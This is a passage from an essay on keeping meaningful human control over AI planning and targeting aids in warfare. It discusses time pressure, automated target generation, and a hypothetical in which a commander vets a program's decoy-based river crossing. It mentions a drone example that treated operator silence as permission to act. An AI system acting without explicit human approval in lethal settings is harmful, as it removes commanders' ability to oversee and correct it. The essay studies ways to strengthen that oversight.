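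The previous proposals mostly try to keep people in control at the machine's speed. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, question the speed itself. They call the problem "extended" because it also affects software that only gives advice.

Some time pressure comes from the situation itself. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. A program that detects it sooner gives leaders more time only if people can check its answer in less time than it saves, and they have to check because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the program saves three minutes and the check takes four, leaders have one minute less to decide.

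Superiors also create time pressure. According to one Israeli source quoted in the chapter, automation raised the output of targets for Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, and officers felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues want systems that slow down high-stakes decisions and warn users when they may be relying too much on the machine. They also want training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure.

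Slowing down is the simplest proposal, and it may be the best when the pressure for speed comes from within the army. The commander has to accept fewer strikes and some missed opportunities. With a fixed building like the school in Minab, waiting would have sacrificed little. But a pause helps only if the officer can use it to learn something, and five more minutes with the same incorrect label would not have saved the school.

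The main obstacle is competition, because an army that takes time to deliberate may lose to a faster one, or its generals may fear that it will. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty but consider the political climate poor, so they suggest national military manuals as the second-best option. An army could begin on its own by slowing only the decisions where the enemy cannot exploit the delay.

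### No field tests so far

None of these proposals appears to have a published field test. The driverless ambulance and its good outcome are fictional. Annett and Giordano report no trial, and Devitt notes that Australia, her case study, has not committed to advance control directives. The closest thing to a fielded version is Patriot's Weapon Safe control, which by Hawley's account did not end the crews' errors.

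A useful trial would mix bad plans with good ones, as with the Gripen pilots' cues, but would give one of these procedures to only half of the staffs. It should also limit the time staffs have to decide, because most of these procedures will look more effective in a quiet classroom than in combat.

### A deception nobody on the staff has tried

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river before dawn. There are fords to the north and south, and the enemy keeps a tank reserve halfway between them. At 1 a.m. a planning program proposes a deception. The brigade should place inflatable tanks at the northern ford, badly enough that enemy drones recognise them as fakes. The enemy will then expect the real attack in the south and send the reserve there. The brigade will cross in the north, with its real tanks hidden among the inflatable ones.

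The commander has 20 minutes to decide, and nobody on her staff has ever tried to get a deception discovered. She and her staff can combine parts of the proposals with ordinary staff work. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what each step might add.

She starts from her intent, which she should have written before the proposal could influence it. She wants two battalions across by 5 a.m. so that the division can follow. Both must be fit to fight the next day, and she would rather cross late than lose one of them. The staff compares this with the program's settings and finds that the program has scored plans only by speed. They add the limit on losses and run the program again, and the same plan ranks first.

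Next, the staff checks the hard limits, which have yes-or-no answers. The ford is shallow enough and there are enough inflatable tanks. The law of war allows an army to mislead the enemy about where it will attack, but not to disguise an attack as something protected, so the plan can't use fake ambulances. One check fails because the program has put the decoys, which attract shells, 300 metres from an occupied farm. A high chance of success doesn't justify ignoring this, so the staff moves the decoys two kilometres away and checks the new site.

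Meanwhile, another officer runs the plan in a simulator that a different team built with a different model of the enemy. The plan succeeded in 85 of 100 runs in the program's own simulator, but in only 50 in this one. Here the enemy's drones see poorly at night, so the enemy often mistakes the inflatable tanks for real ones and sends his reserve north, towards the crossing. Neither number is the true chance of success, but the staff can see from the difference which assumption to worry about.

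The commander then asks the program for its most important assumptions. The plan works only if the enemy sees the decoys by 2 a.m., recognises them as fakes, sends his reserve south and can't bring it back within 90 minutes. She also asks for a contrasting option, the best plan if the enemy believes the decoys are real. The program proposes crossing in the south.

Comparing the two plans gives her a third. Both use the same decoys and differ only in where the brigade crosses, so she can keep her force between the fords, watch where the reserve goes and cross at the other ford. Suppose the reserve would go south on 60 nights out of 100, go north on 30 and stay put on 10. The original plan could work on at most 60 of those nights. The new one could work on up to 90, or 81 if the scouts report the reserve's movement correctly nine times out of ten. However, the brigade must prepare both fords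 and drive further in the dark.

Her abort conditions depend on things that somebody can see. The brigade will not cross unless the scouts have watched the reserve move at least ten kilometres away from the chosen ford by 3 a.m. It will also not cross if the scouts lose sight of the reserve. A named officer will decide by 3.30, because after that the first company will be on the far bank and stopping would strand it. The power to abort is the most valuable control the commander has here, because it lets her use a fact at 3 a.m. that nobody could have known at 1.20, although DiNapoli may be right that a person can have meaningful control without that power.

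She spends the last minute recording her reasons, before anyone knows the result. She says what she expects the enemy to do, why she changed the program's plan and what still worries her. The software saves its version, its settings and the results from both simulators. If the crossing goes wrong, investigators can see what she knew at the time.

Afterwards, the staff reviews the forecast as well as the outcome. If the reserve went south because of an order from the day before, a successful crossing is almost no evidence that the decoys worked. The staff should also review the plans it refused or aborted, as far as anyone can tell what would have happened, because otherwise it will learn only from the plans it carried out. After a hundred such forecasts, it could also check whether figures like the program's 85 per cent are accurate.

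### When 20 minutes become 30 seconds

If the proposal appeared after the enemy had begun to move, and the commander had 30 seconds, an officer reading aloud at 150 words a minute could read 75 words. She would not have time for a second simulator, a discussion of assumptions or a contrasting plan, so she could not come up with her better version.

When the commander has little time to decide, most of the safeguards that still work are ones people prepared earlier. Her written intent and standing abort conditions still apply. Software can check some hard limits in a second, such as the distance from the decoys to the nearest building, if someone has entered them and the map is correct. It can also record the proposal and her answer automatically, and the later review need not be any shorter. Rehearsal helps too. Devitt cites research which found that training people without time pressure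 to handle uncertain information helped them decide faster later.

For a manoeuvre that nobody has rehearsed, the default answer should usually be no. The staff should have a familiar plan ready so that refusing doesn't mean doing nothing. The drone in the Modern War Institute's example had the opposite default, treating the operator's silence as permission. The commander may also be able to approve only part of the proposal. Putting out the decoys commits her to very little if the site is safe, so she could approve that part in 30 seconds and decide about the crossing later.

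Refusal is a poor default if a missile will hit the headquarters in 30 seconds. The crew then needs a defence that has already been tested and authorised for such an attack, and an untried tactic makes sense only if every familiar one is hopeless. The commander can only prepare for a deadline imposed by the enemy, but if her own headquarters created the deadline by demanding more decisions per hour, it can give her back the 20 minutes.
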